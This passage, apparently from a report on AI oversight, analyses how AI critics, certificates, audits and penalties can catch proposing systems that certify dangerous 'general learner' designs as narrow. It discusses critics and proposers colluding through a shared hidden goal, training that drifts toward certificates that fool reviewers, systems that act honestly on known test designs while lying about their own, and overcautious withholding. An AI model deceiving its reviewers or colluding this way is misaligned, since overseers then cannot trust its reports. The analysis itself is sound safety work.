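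Nobody has shown that an AI critic is better than a human reviewer at predicting which unbuilt designs will become general learners, so the conditions under which a critic helps may not hold for forecasts. They are more likely to hold for specific objections that the reviewer can check, such as one that points to the line of code that shuffles the sensors.

### Shared blind spots

In the Bayes example, two of the 20 general learners are certified as narrow. A critic that independently catches 90 percent of general learners would miss, on average, 0.2 of these per 1,000 designs, but one with the same blind spots as the proposing system would miss both.

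The evidence suggests that leading models share a lot of blind spots. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts from GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found that the models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, while the figure for human forecasters is typically 0.1 to 0.3. If three forecasts are equally good and their errors have correlation r, averaging them multiplies the variance of the error by

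(1 + 2r) / 3.

With errors correlated at r = 0.77, the typical error shrinks by only 8 percent. It would shrink by 32 percent at r = 0.2, and by 42 percent if the errors were independent.

Using a more capable model doesn't easily solve the problem of shared errors. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models make more similar mistakes as they become more capable, and suggests that switching to a different architecture may not be enough to make their mistakes diverse again. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found especially similar errors among accurate models and among models that share a developer or a base architecture. It therefore makes sense to use a critic from another company, and to have a person or an experiment check the points on which both systems agree. Neither paper tested judgments about designs, where errors could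 overlap more or less.

A critic may also withhold objections it could make. If the proposing system and the critic are copies of one model with a hidden goal, that goal may lead both to let a general learner through, and more debate between them wouldn't help.

### When certified designs win approval more often

If reviewers accept certified designs more often, and engineers train the next version of the proposing system on approved designs, training will favor certificates that persuade reviewers, whether or not they are true. This can happen without any version of the system intending to deceive. In OpenAI's experiment with the weak grader, the main answers drifted toward fooling the grader while the confessions improved. A certificate that decides whether a design gets built would be rewarded as the main answers were. One remedy is to keep reviewers' verdicts out of the system's training,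 though the system may still understand from its instructions that its operators want its designs approved.

Penalties can help if audits expose enough false certificates. Let V be the value of an approval to the proposing system or its developer, P the penalty for a false certificate, and c the chance of exposure. If an exposed design also loses its approval, lying pays on average whenever

(1 − c)V > cP.

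Suppose auditors train one in ten certified designs at full size in a sandbox, and their tests detect half of the general learners among them. Then c is 0.05, and the penalty P must exceed 19 times V to deter lying. Auditing half of the certified designs raises c to 0.25 and lowers the necessary penalty to three times V. The reviewer can also reward admissions, as confession training does. If admitting that a design is general earns half of V, the penalty needed when c is 0.05 falls from 19 to 9 times V, and a narrow design still earns the most reward.

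During training, an AI system can be penalized with a lower reward, which makes similar certificates less likely. After training, the penalty has to apply to the developer, because the system can't pay a fine. The developer might lose access to a faster review or have to pay for more audits.

Auditors usually can't tell whether a false certificate was a lie or a mistake. Penalizing both gives the developer a reason to improve the system's forecasts, but it may also make the system overcautious. If the system withheld certificates from 99 percent of general learners and 50 percent of narrow systems, the risk that a certified design is a general learner would fall to 0.04 percent. But 490 of the 980 narrow designs would have no certificate, and the property company might do just as well to go back to design A.

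Audits also provide estimates of the rates that were made up for the Bayes example. Reviewers can submit designs whose results they already know and count how many of the general learners the system certifies as narrow. If it certifies none of 60 general learners, the upper bound on its rate of false certificates for designs of that kind is about 5 percent, as with the 60 flat curves. But the system may have read about published designs in its training data, or it may recognize the test. It also has no stake in whether anyone builds the reviewers' designs, so it could judge all 60 honestly and still lie about its own.
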